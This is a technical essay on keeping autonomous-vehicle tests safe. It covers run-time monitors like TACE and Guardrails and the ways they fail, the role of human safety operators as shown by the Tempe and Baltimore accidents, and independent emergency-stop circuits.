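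For tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California, APL ran the autonomy and the Watchdog on two separate Raspberry Pi computers, so that a crash of the autonomy software could not stop the Watchdog. The team ran ten scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one, two small Lynx aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close. Each aircraft's Watchdog then ended the search and sent its aircraft to a different holding point, which kept the two apart.

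The base's test unit flew TACE on a hand-launched Lynx from 26 to 28 February 2019. The system turned the aircraft back as it approached a virtual border, Thuloweit reported in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*. On 25 July the unit moved on to a jet about 12 feet (3.7 metres) long, according to Casem in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*. The plan was to let the jet fly itself out of bounds and have TACE bring it back. The article does not report how well this worked.

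The earlier aircraft flew at about 30 knots and the jet at about 250. With a 60-degree bank and a 2-second delay, the earlier aircraft would need about 45 metres to avoid crossing a fence it approached head-on, and the jet would need about 1,230 metres. Success with the earlier aircraft is therefore weak evidence that the same software would react early enough on the jet.

#### Attempts to prove the Watchdog correct

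APL developed the core of the Watchdog between 2006 and 2012 for a NASA solar probe (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017, *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog*). The core was a state machine, a program that is always in one of several named states and moves between them according to fixed rules. On a spacecraft it had to handle one fault at a time, but a test aircraft may leave its area and approach another aircraft at the same time.

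APL therefore experimented with a design in which several states can be active at once. Each state has a condition that must be true, such as "the aircraft is outside the box". The program repeats three steps, in the simulations about once a second:

1. It finds all the states whose conditions are true, and ranks the unsafe ones by urgency.
2. It looks for a path from the most urgent one to the safest state it can reach.
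3. It issues the command for the next step on that path.

In one simulation, an aircraft that had left its area was flying back when it came near another aircraft. The program switched to avoiding the other aircraft, then resumed the return. The original autonomy regained control only after the aircraft crossed a second line further inside the area, which kept control from switching back and forth at the edge. But an aircraft that deliberately chased another could still push it across the boundary repeatedly.

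Early testing also exposed a serious fault in which no state was active, so the program issued no commands and the simulated aircraft drifted. Each test director can write a different set of rules, and Lowman and Van Besien expected occasional logical errors in them, some of which could be dangerous. They proposed translating every set of rules into mathematical statements and having a solver prove them before the flight. Two of these statements would be that at least one state is always active and that the program can reach any goal state from any current state.

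In 2017 the proof was still only planned. APL researchers Genin, Dietrich and colleagues later applied the same idea to a ground vehicle, building a formally verified fallback controller for a one-fifth-scale vehicle in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (2023). They wrote that a system for safely testing autonomous aircraft had already demonstrated the approach. In difficult simulations, the controller greatly reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, as it was designed to do. This may be because a proof covers only the motion that its equations describe.

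#### TACE since 2023

TACE returned to flight in a new programme at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on 20 July 2023. According to DVIDS's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, the test team programmed the autonomy of an Osprey MK III drone to fly out of its permitted airspace. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the Watchdog disengaged the autonomy and sent the drone to a safe point. The team made five flights totalling 2.7 hours over three days, while crewed aircraft continued to use the airfield.

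Testing this way was better than waiting for a real error, because it made the autonomous system misbehave on every approach. But it covered only one kind of misbehaviour, on a small drone.

In August 2023, Johns Hopkins APL announced that TACE would provide the monitor for Autonomy Prime, a US Air Force programme that helps companies test their autonomy software quickly and cheaply. One of those companies, Near Earth Autonomy, flew at the Eglin proving ground in October 2023 and again in October 2024. In the second test, its drone detected and avoided an Air Force drone on two flights, King reported in *Developer, AF aerial systems conduct flight test together*. The article does not mention TACE, so these flights are not evidence of how the Watchdog performs with outside software.

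### Guardrails on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that Lockheed Martin modified for testing new flight software, including AI that has flown it in mock dogfights. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards. Guardrails passed all 14 test points in five flights, which is too few to establish a low failure rate. As far as the researchers know, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

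A human pilot, not an AI, supplied the unsafe commands by deliberately trying to break the limits. Guardrails blended those commands with the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. A level turn moves the aircraft away from a fence without taking it through the altitude floor or ceiling. For the g-force limits, Guardrails capped the command instead.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | Result |
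|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet (5,700 to 6,900 metres) | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limit |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then kept rolling towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
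| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| All three kinds of limit | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The aircraft kept to the fence and floor, with slight g-force overshoots |

In the altitude test, blending left the pilot with partial control throughout, because the blending parameter stayed below 1. The parameter quickly fell to zero when the pilot flew away from the ceiling. But during the attack on the geofence, it was close to 1 for the whole 25 seconds, and the pilot had almost no influence on the roll.

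The mathematical proof sets only mild conditions on the desired commands, and none of them depends on whether a person or a program produced the commands, so in that sense a hostile pilot is a fair substitute for an AI. But the pilot followed a test plan, whereas a faulty network might alternate between extreme commands several times a second. The real aircraft responds to commands with a delay, and the flights do not show how it would respond to such rapid changes. A sensible next test would replay such commands through Guardrails, first in simulation and then in flight at a high altitude.

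### How monitors fail

#### A wrong model of the vehicle

A safe set's reliability depends on how accurately the aircraft's motion is predicted. Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind, and assumes that the aircraft follows roll and g-force commands with a simple lag. The real response was more complicated, which caused the g-force overshoots. Singletary and colleagues say that extra margin or a more detailed model would remove the overshoots. They also cite research on walking robots and drones in which safety filters worked despite much simpler models.

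This is a reasonable defence of simple models, but the team still shouldn't guess the margin. They should measure how far the vehicle's real backup manoeuvres depart from the predicted ones and add at least the largest difference to the limit. In the turning example, wind alone would account for 170 metres of the margin.

A monitor can also compare the vehicle's actual motion with the prediction during the flight. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019) describes a monitor whose designers proved it safe with theorem-proving software. According to the paper, some of the guarantees no longer hold if the vehicle's motion departs from the model's predictions. The range should then treat the mismatch itself as a violation and end the run, because every later prediction is doubtful.

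The backup manoeuvre may also rely on the same faulty component as the controller it replaces. The TACE Watchdog, for example, sends its commands through the vehicle's autopilot. If the autopilot has the wrong weight-and-balance figures, as in the YFQ-42A crash, it could fail to fly the backup manoeuvre too. No monitor that works through the autopilot can fix this, so the vehicle needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the autopilot.

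#### Bad position data

A monitor that receives a false position will enforce the fence in the wrong place, which is one reason for a range to track the vehicle independently. Fenn and colleagues include trusted inputs in the definition of run-time assurance, and they warn against giving the monitor data that the AI's own software has already processed. Engineers who do this must also develop that software to the monitor's standard.

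#### Limits that conflict

Two limits can require opposite actions, as when an aircraft has a geofence on its left and another aircraft on its right. Guardrails combines its limits by using whichever has the smallest margin. If the aircraft could reach the geofence in 8 seconds and the altitude floor in 3, the floor would determine how strongly the system intervenes. Margins in different units, such as metres and seconds, would first need a common scale. For the geofence, Guardrails uses the aircraft's velocity to convert distance into a time to collision.

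The smallest margin measures only how urgent the situation is, so the backup manoeuvre itself has to satisfy all the limits at once. A level turn can keep the aircraft within a fence, a floor and a ceiling, but it might lead into another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues therefore leave collision avoidance, which would use a different backup manoeuvre, to future work. The experimental version of TACE ranks the violations and deals with the most urgent first, which is more flexible but harder to prove safe.

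Sometimes no manoeuvre can satisfy every limit, so the test director should decide before the flight which limits take priority. Limits that protect people come first, and the aircraft's own g-force limit can come last if nobody is on board. It is better to choose starting positions and routes that avoid such conflicts.

#### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Some monitors are meant to recognise inputs that will confuse an AI. Fenn and colleagues point out that these monitors are hard to specify because the inputs are surprises by definition. Many such monitors are also built with machine learning, so they raise the same problem as the AI they monitor.

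Monitors of physical limits avoid much of this difficulty, because they can detect that a vehicle is heading for the fence without having to recognise a confusing image. But they protect only against the outcomes they are set up to detect. In the MK30 crash of February 2025, the drone descended onto a cart inside its test area, so a geofence would not have responded. The oscillation after the unplanned climb might have triggered a tilt limit, although probably too late to save the aircraft.

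Adding monitors for more hazards can make a system harder to verify. Logan (2025), writing for the company Shield AI, describes work on a system with multiple monitors for its Hivemind autonomy software, designed to follow an industry standard for run-time assurance. Fenn and colleagues warn that choosing between several monitors and backup manoeuvres may require judgement under uncertainty, which can make the switching logic as hard to verify as the autonomy. They are more hopeful where engineers can specify the logic exactly, since a formal proof may then be possible. A range should therefore keep the automatic limits few and simple, and rely on distance and human observers to protect against unusual hazards.

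#### Monitors that spoil the test

A monitor that intervenes too early may keep the vehicle safe but limit what testers learn. Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor. Its designers suggest addressing this with better backup manoeuvres or a different blending function. In the earlier blending example, doubling β would cut the system's influence at a margin of 1 second from 37 to 14 percent.

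Intervening late gives the pilot more freedom but makes the correction more abrupt. The designers think that stronger intervention near the limit would have reduced the bobbing in the altitude test but left the pilot with less control. They kept the weaker setting because they considered pilot control a high priority. That reason largely doesn't apply when the controller is an unproven AI and nobody is on board, so the range can choose the stronger setting.

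A range can often avoid the trade-off by giving the autonomy a boundary well inside the one that the monitor enforces. If the autonomy stays inside its boundary, the monitor never acts. If it crosses the boundary, the engineers can see how far it strays before the monitor turns it back. For the 100-metre-per-second aircraft, an inner boundary 1,000 metres from the real fence would leave 210 metres to observe the error in a head-on approach before the monitor acts.

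The Department of Defense expects run-time assurance to allow bolder tests, because a mistake by the autonomy no longer has to end in a crash. It also notes that run-time assurance makes the system more complex and adds computing load and another component to verify. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefits for a slow robot in a large fenced field, but a monitor may be the only safeguard that can act in time for a fast aircraft near the edge of its test range.

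## People who watch and take over

A safety operator watches the vehicle and takes over when needed. The operator can respond to dangers that an automatic monitor's limits don't cover, such as a rower entering the test area. The operator usually does this with an override, which transfers control from the autonomous system to another controller, often the operator, while the vehicle keeps moving.

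### Three places to watch from

An operator on board has the most direct access to the controls. The steering wheel and pedals work without a radio, and the operator can feel the vehicle start to swerve. Safety pilots did this job in the X-62A's AI dogfights. But an operator on board can get hurt, and most small drones and boats have no room for one.

An operator in a chase vehicle can see the test vehicle from outside, along with anything approaching it. Commands must go by radio, and the chase vehicle must stay close enough to see but far enough away to be safe. On 23 June 2025, an uncrewed vessel flipped a support boat during a US Navy test off California. The Navy stopped the test early and called for help to rescue a tugboat captain from the water, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A chase vehicle can also disturb the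 test if the autonomy detects and reacts to it.

An operator at a remote station is out of danger and can consult the range's tracking display. But cameras show only part of the scene, the operator cannot intervene if the link fails, and any delay in the link means the vehicle travels further before it responds. If the picture arrives 0.3 seconds late and the command takes another 0.2 seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels a further 7.5 metres before responding.

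SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (J3018, 2020) covers only operators inside the vehicle. SAE judged at the time that too little was known about remote test driving to offer even preliminary guidance.

Britain is more permissive. The November 2023 version of the UK government's *Code of Practice* for trials on public roads allows the safety driver to be inside or outside the vehicle, provided they are "ready, able, and willing" to resume control and have a full view of the road ahead. The government revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Vehicles without a safety driver go through a separate process, described in the UK government's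 *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026).

The most relevant of these documents for a test range is probably *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884), from BSI, the British national standards body. It applies to private land as well as public roads, whereas J3018 excludes closed courses. It covers operators inside the vehicle and those outside who keep it in sight. A companion BSI specification, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, deals with operators on board and includes assurance that the override works, which a team needs before it can count an operator as a safeguard. All these documents are about road vehicles, so teams with boats or aircraft have to adapt them.

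### The time a takeover needs

A takeover has four steps, and the vehicle keeps moving during all of them:

1. The operator notices that something is wrong.
2. The operator judges whether the vehicle will deal with it unaided.
3. The operator reaches the control and uses it.
4. The operator regains command of a vehicle that may already be turning, braking or sliding.

The second step is unique to supervising automation. A driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, but a safety operator first has to judge whether the vehicle has detected the pedestrian too. For a moment, the operator cannot tell whether the vehicle is about to brake.

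A takeover can go wrong even when the operator responds promptly. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the operator of another Uber test car took control and steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, but hit a parked car.

On the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, the operator took manual control 3 seconds after the car sounded an alert that its automated driving system was disengaging, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The alert came about 19 minutes before the car hit a pedestrian. A single response by one person is weak evidence of the average takeover time, and this was an easy case because the operator didn't have to notice the need to take over herself.

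At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers 50 metres in 3 seconds. Even a somewhat quicker takeover of 2.5 seconds uses up 42 metres before the brakes begin to work. The next table assumes a takeover of 2.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, as in the earlier buffer calculation:

| Speed | Distance during the takeover | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 12.5 m | 2.5 m | 15 m |
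| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 25 m | 10 m | 35 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 37.5 m | 22.5 m | 60 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 50 m | 40 m | 90 m |

At lower speeds, a vehicle covers most of its stopping distance while the operator is still reacting. Better brakes therefore help less than an operator who is already looking at the right place with a foot over the pedal.

The takeover time also affects the size of the test area. The earlier 55-metre buffer for a ground vehicle was based on a 2-second delay. If the alarm takes 0.7 seconds and a person then needs 2.5 seconds to respond, the delay is 3.2 seconds and the buffer must be 73 metres. Without an alarm, the buffer can't be calculated because nobody knows how long the operator will take to notice the problem.

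### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was on its second lap of an 11-mile (18-kilometre) public test route. One operator sat in the driver's seat. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman began to cross the road ahead, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

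| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
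| 1.5 s | It reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | It classifies her as a bicycle again, fully in the car's path, and recognises an emergency |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

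The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for the possibility that someone away from a crosswalk might intend to cross.

The software then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, for emergencies that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. After the second was up, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

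The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. If it had then braked at 7 metres per second squared, reaching that deceleration within a third of a second, it would have arrived at about 37 km/h instead of 63, with roughly a third of the kinetic energy.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, also ended with either no collision or a much slower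 one.

All this left the operator as the main protection. She had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

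An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. It was moving at 20 metres per second and needed about 22 metres to stop at the braking rate police measured at the site. That left the operator 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to take over. Taking over in 2.5 seconds would just have avoided the collision, while taking 3 seconds would have led to an impact at about 44 km/h. The NTSB estimates that the operator had only 1.9 seconds from the same point, and it gives an overall range of 2 to 4 seconds, depending on when the operator first noticed the pedestrian.

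The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

### The Baltimore collision

On 7 August 2024, during a 72-hour test on the Patapsco River in Baltimore, a 16-foot (4.9-metre) autonomous boat hit a 27-foot (8.2-metre) rowing scull from a local club and cut it in half. The rower had jumped into the river moments before the impact, according to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*.

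The observers were on a separate crewed boat just north of where the collision happened. Their boat was within the area that the autonomous boat's collision avoidance system scanned, and the system would have treated it as an obstacle, so the test team switched the system off. The autonomous boat could then run its test with the observers nearby, but it would not avoid anyone else either.

The US Coast Guard closed its investigation in March 2026. It found that the team had cut the observing crew from three people to two, and that both had looked away at the same time. The test also took place at a site that had not been agreed on. The observers had a working stop control but used it only after the impact.

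The stop control's reliability therefore made no difference. If the boat had been moving at 5 metres per second, for example, looking away for 10 seconds would have let it travel 50 metres unobserved. The rower had no reason to expect a boat that would not give way.

The change of site also matters because any warnings or closures arranged for the agreed site don't protect people at the new one.

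### How the two accidents compare

Both teams removed an automatic safeguard because it interfered with the test, and both then had fewer people watching than before:

| | Tempe, 2018 | Baltimore, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Public road on Uber's planned route | Public river, outside the agreed sites |
| Safeguard switched off | The Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | The boat's collision avoidance |
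| Reason | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | The observers' boat was within the detection area |
| Change in crew | From two people to one | From three people to two |
| Attention | The operator repeatedly looked down towards her phone | Both observers looked away at once |
| Response | Steering 0.02 seconds before impact | Stop control used after impact |

In Tempe, the operator neglected the task for much of the trip, breaking a company rule. In Baltimore, two people looking away at the same moment was enough to cause the failure, and that can happen to a conscientious crew. Disciplining operators might have helped in Tempe but would be a poor remedy for lapses like the one in Baltimore.

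The technical conflicts did not justify testing without protection. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's brake commands should take priority, so the Volvo's safeguards could stay on. In Baltimore, the team might have kept the observers outside the detection area, or programmed the system to ignore one boat with a known position. If neither was possible, the test needed water that the team could close to other boats.

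Neither place was a cleared test range. On closed land or water with soft or simulated obstacles, the same lapses of attention would probably have damaged only equipment. The operators in these tests had to compensate for a lack of safe distance as well as a lack of automation.

### Making operators more dependable

#### A second person

A second person helps most if the two don't look away at the same time. Suppose each looks away 34 percent of the time, like the operator in Tempe. If they look away independently, both are looking away about 12 percent of the time. But if the same thing distracts both, such as a problem with the test equipment, that figure can approach 34 percent, and the second person adds almost nothing.

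Uber put two people in each test car until autumn 2017. One watched the road while the other, in the passenger seat, recorded events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to a single operator, with a tablet that made recording simpler. This allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of safety and made the remaining operator's task harder, since using the tablet meant looking away from the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again.

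The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's industry guidance, *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), recommends at least two people on board during early testing, with a clear division of labour. The UK government asks organisations to consider more than one safety driver or operator. SAE International took up the consortium's advice when it revised J3018 (SAE International, 2020).

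Baltimore shows that having two people is not enough. One of them should have no duty except to watch the vehicle and its surroundings, and should look away only after the other has confirmed taking over. Giving each person a stop control also helps. If one has to shout and the other takes a second to understand, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels another 20 metres in that time.

#### Short shifts

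The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every 2 hours of automated operation, or more often in complex surroundings. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test drivers, and points instead to the limits for pilots, truck drivers and train crews. After the crash, Uber limited its operators to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 hours.

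Breaks are a sensible precaution against tiredness, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. For long tests, the main benefit of a shift limit may be that the team has to plan for enough people. A continuous 72-hour watch with 15 minutes off after every 2 hours includes 32 breaks. Somebody has to cover each one, because otherwise a crew of two would have only one person watching.

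#### Attention monitoring

A camera can show where the operator is looking. Uber had inward-facing cameras before the Tempe crash, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

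After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. In roughly the last 3 minutes of the crash trip, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. A chime set to 3 seconds would have sounded seven times, giving a supervisor good reason to end the trip.

Attention monitoring would have been much less useful during the final glance. The chime would have sounded about 3 seconds before impact, when the car was about 56 metres away. The car needed 22 metres to stop, so the operator would have had about 1.7 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. Attention monitoring is therefore better at detecting a bad habit early than at preventing a crash during a single lapse.

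A camera can't detect whether someone who is facing forward is thinking about the road. The NTSB said only that Uber's second operator and real-time monitoring begin to address the shortcomings, and it gave no figures for how much they reduced inattention.

#### Selection and training

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends choosing operators with at least three years' driving experience, no serious recent traffic offences and a habit of expecting the technology to fail. They should first learn to handle the vehicle manually, including emergency manoeuvres, and then practise on a closed course while an instructor introduces faults. The consortium rules out deliberate faults on public roads. Before each trip, someone should brief the operators on software changes and known weaknesses, which is particularly useful when the vehicle's behaviour may have changed since the previous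 week.

According to *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*, the skills operators need also depend on how mature the vehicle is, and those testing early prototypes have to intervene more often. Quick and accurate handling matters most for them, while the difficulty in supervising more advanced vehicles is staying alert for hours when almost nothing happens.

Training alone did not prevent the Tempe crash. The operator had completed Uber's three-week programme, which included tests with motorised dummies and pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She knew what to do and had taken over promptly when an alert sounded earlier that evening, but her training could not help while she wasn't watching the road.

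#### Rules for taking over early

Operators need a rule for when to take over, because waiting until they are certain leaves too little time to act. When Uber's software suppressed braking in an emergency, the company expected operators to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. Once a collision is imminent, an operator may have less than a second to respond.

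A better rule is based on the distance that a takeover requires, which is 60 metres at 15 metres per second, according to the table above. With a 15-metre margin, the rule could be to take over whenever a person is within 75 metres of the vehicle's path ahead and the vehicle has not begun to slow down. The operator then doesn't have to guess what the software will do. Markers beside the track can make the distance easy to judge.

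An operator who takes over early to protect a person in the test will end many runs before engineers learn whether the vehicle would have coped. Replacing the person with a dummy mostly solves this problem, because the operator can safely wait longer. Engineers can also run the recorded scene in simulation to see what the software would have done next.

The team needs equally clear rules for when not to start a test. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium advises repeating the pre-trip checks after any change to the crew, the vehicle or the trip. Such a rule would have applied to the crew, the collision avoidance and perhaps the site in Baltimore. It works only if whoever does the checks can refuse to let the test begin.

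### Whether a person is a real safeguard against rare failures

The argument against relying on operators is that they become less attentive as the vehicle improves. The NTSB concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures when they were rare. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and the NTSB has linked it to two crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems.

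Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. An operator on such a route can watch for many hours without needing to act, and so come to believe that looking away is harmless. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, whose members test autonomous vehicles, warns that operators must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer.

Better software can still make a test safer even if the operator misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose that an early vehicle makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and its operator misses 2 percent of them, or two in 1,000 hours. If a later version makes such an error only once in 1,000 hours but its operator misses 34 percent, the expected number of missed errors over the same period falls to 0.34. The test is then about six times safer, although the software makes dangerous errors 100 times less often. A team that assumed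 the operator was as alert as before would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 17.

Defenders of safety operators can point out that the Tempe operator was watching television, rather than trying and failing to stay alert. The same investigation found that an attentive person would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, even though the software had misinterpreted the scene for more than 4 seconds. People can recognise a rower or a woman with a bicycle even if no one has defined either as a hazard.

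A test range can also make the operator's task easier than it was on Uber's laps. Staff can divide the work into runs of a few minutes, tell the operator which manoeuvre is coming and have someone else record the results. Failures then surprise the operator less, even if they remain uncommon. These conditions should help, but the accidents do not show how much.

Operators are most useful when trouble develops slowly, such as a boat drifting towards a shipping lane, or when they can stop a test before it becomes dangerous. They are a weak safeguard against sudden and rare failures, and a poor last defence when a hazard leaves them too little time to take over. In the MK30 crashes of December 2024, for example, a remote pilot would have had only about 4 seconds to diagnose the fault and restart the propellers.

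The risk budget should account for the failures operators miss. If the automatic safeguards fail once in 1,000 times and an operator would miss a third of those failures, adding the operator reduces the combined failure rate only to one in 3,000, and only if the cause of the automatic failure does not also mislead the operator. A team without evidence of how often its operators respond in time should leave them out of the calculation but still have them watch.

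## Stopping the vehicle

Once an operator or a monitor detects trouble, there must be a way to physically stop the vehicle, even if the autonomy software has crashed or is commanding full speed. The vehicle must also be safe after it stops. A stopped car on an empty track is usually safe, but a stopped boat drifts and a stopped aircraft falls, so test ranges use several responses of increasing severity.

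### From a pause to destruction

| Response | When it is safe | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the autonomy | The vehicle can stand still and its basic controls work | A few seconds of test time |
| Hold position or circle | The vehicle knows its position and has clear space around it | Fuel or battery charge |
| Return to a chosen point | Navigation works and the route stays inside the cleared area | The rest of the run, and an energy reserve |
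| Land or pull over | The vehicle can find a clear spot and reach it | The run, and possibly some damage |
| Cut propulsion | Nobody is below or ahead | Usually the aircraft; a car or boat often survives |
| Destroy the vehicle | All the debris will land in the cleared area | The vehicle, and perhaps the evidence on board |

The mild responses depend most on the vehicle working properly. To return, it needs a correct position, a working autopilot, a stored route and enough energy, whereas cutting the engine may need only a switch. A navigation fault can therefore rule out holding, returning and choosing a landing place all at once, leaving the team with the two most expensive responses.

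Some equipment offers more than one level of stop. AutonomouStuff's *SafeStop Wireless Emergency Stop System* (2019), a product data sheet, describes a transmitter that can pause or stop a vehicle up to 6 miles (10 kilometres) away. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Development of a Multi-Level Emergency Stop System for Unmanned Vehicles*, describes an add-on with three switches. Users decide what each switch does, so the same equipment can go on a ground vehicle, a boat or an aircraft.

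A headwind can make a drone's return take much longer than expected. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in 5.6 minutes in still air, but needs nearly 12 minutes against a headwind of 8 metres per second. If the battery has only 8 minutes of charge left, the drone will come down on the way back against that wind.

Cutting propulsion does not stop a ground vehicle quickly. A car that coasts from 15 metres per second, slowing at 0.2 metres per second squared, travels about 560 metres before stopping, compared with 22.5 metres under the braking assumed earlier. An emergency stop should therefore cut propulsion and apply the brakes.

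Avular's *Emergency stop controller*, a manual for a wheeled robot, warns that a sudden stop may tip the robot over if its payload has a high centre of mass. As a rough rule, a robot tips forward when its deceleration exceeds *g* × *b* ÷ *h*, where *b* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to its front wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. If *b* is 0.25 metres and *h* is 0.5 metres, the robot can brake at up to 4.9 metres per second squared. A taller payload that raises *h* to 0.7 metres reduces the limit to 3.5.

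Explosives are used mainly on rockets, where they break open the tanks or motors so that the propellant doesn't reach the ground in one piece. For aircraft, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as standard 319, suggests that it may be preferable to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls out of control. The ground crew then doesn't have to handle explosives, but the aircraft comes down in one piece.

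### A circuit that does not need the autonomy

A stop button is little use if its signal passes through the software that has failed. On an electric ground vehicle, an independent stop could work like this:

1. A hand-held transmitter sends a heartbeat, a signal repeated at a fixed interval, ten times a second.
2. A separate receiver on the vehicle, with its own antenna and battery, checks each heartbeat and restarts a timer.
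3. While the timer is running, the receiver powers a relay, an electrically operated switch. The closed relay supplies current to the motor and holds the brakes off against springs.
4. The relay opens if someone presses stop, the timer runs out, the receiver loses power or its wire to the relay breaks. The motor then loses current and the springs apply the brakes.
5. The relay stays open until a person resets it.

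The autonomy computer is not involved in these steps. The vehicle can move only while the relay has power, so a flat battery or a broken wire in the stop system just ends the run. If the relay needed power to stop the vehicle instead, the same faults would disable the stop, and the team might not find out until someone pressed the button.

The relay can still fail, because a surge of current can weld its contacts shut. Two relays in series reduce this risk, since either can break the circuit, but one surge could weld both.

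#### A separate radio

If the stop command and the ordinary control commands share a radio, one fault can disable both. The U.S. Army test procedure *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) requires an independent emergency shutdown, meaning one that does not use the vehicle's own data link, on any vehicle that can injure or kill someone. It also requires testers to verify that the shutdown works before any other testing or training. The procedure covers remotely driven vehicles and excludes autonomous ones, but the case for a separate link is at least as strong for autonomous vehicles.

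Two radios can still fail from the same cause. A hill can block both, and a strong nearby transmitter may drown out both if they use the same frequency band. A heartbeat signal protects against this because the vehicle stops when the signal fails to arrive, whatever the reason.

#### How long to wait for a heartbeat

A short timer stops the vehicle sooner but also causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose the radio loses 5 percent of its heartbeats at random. In a 20-minute run with ten heartbeats a second, the vehicle will miss three in a row about 1.4 times, so a timer that allows only two consecutive misses would interrupt most runs. Five in a row will happen only about once in 280 runs. Waiting for five instead of three takes another 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres.

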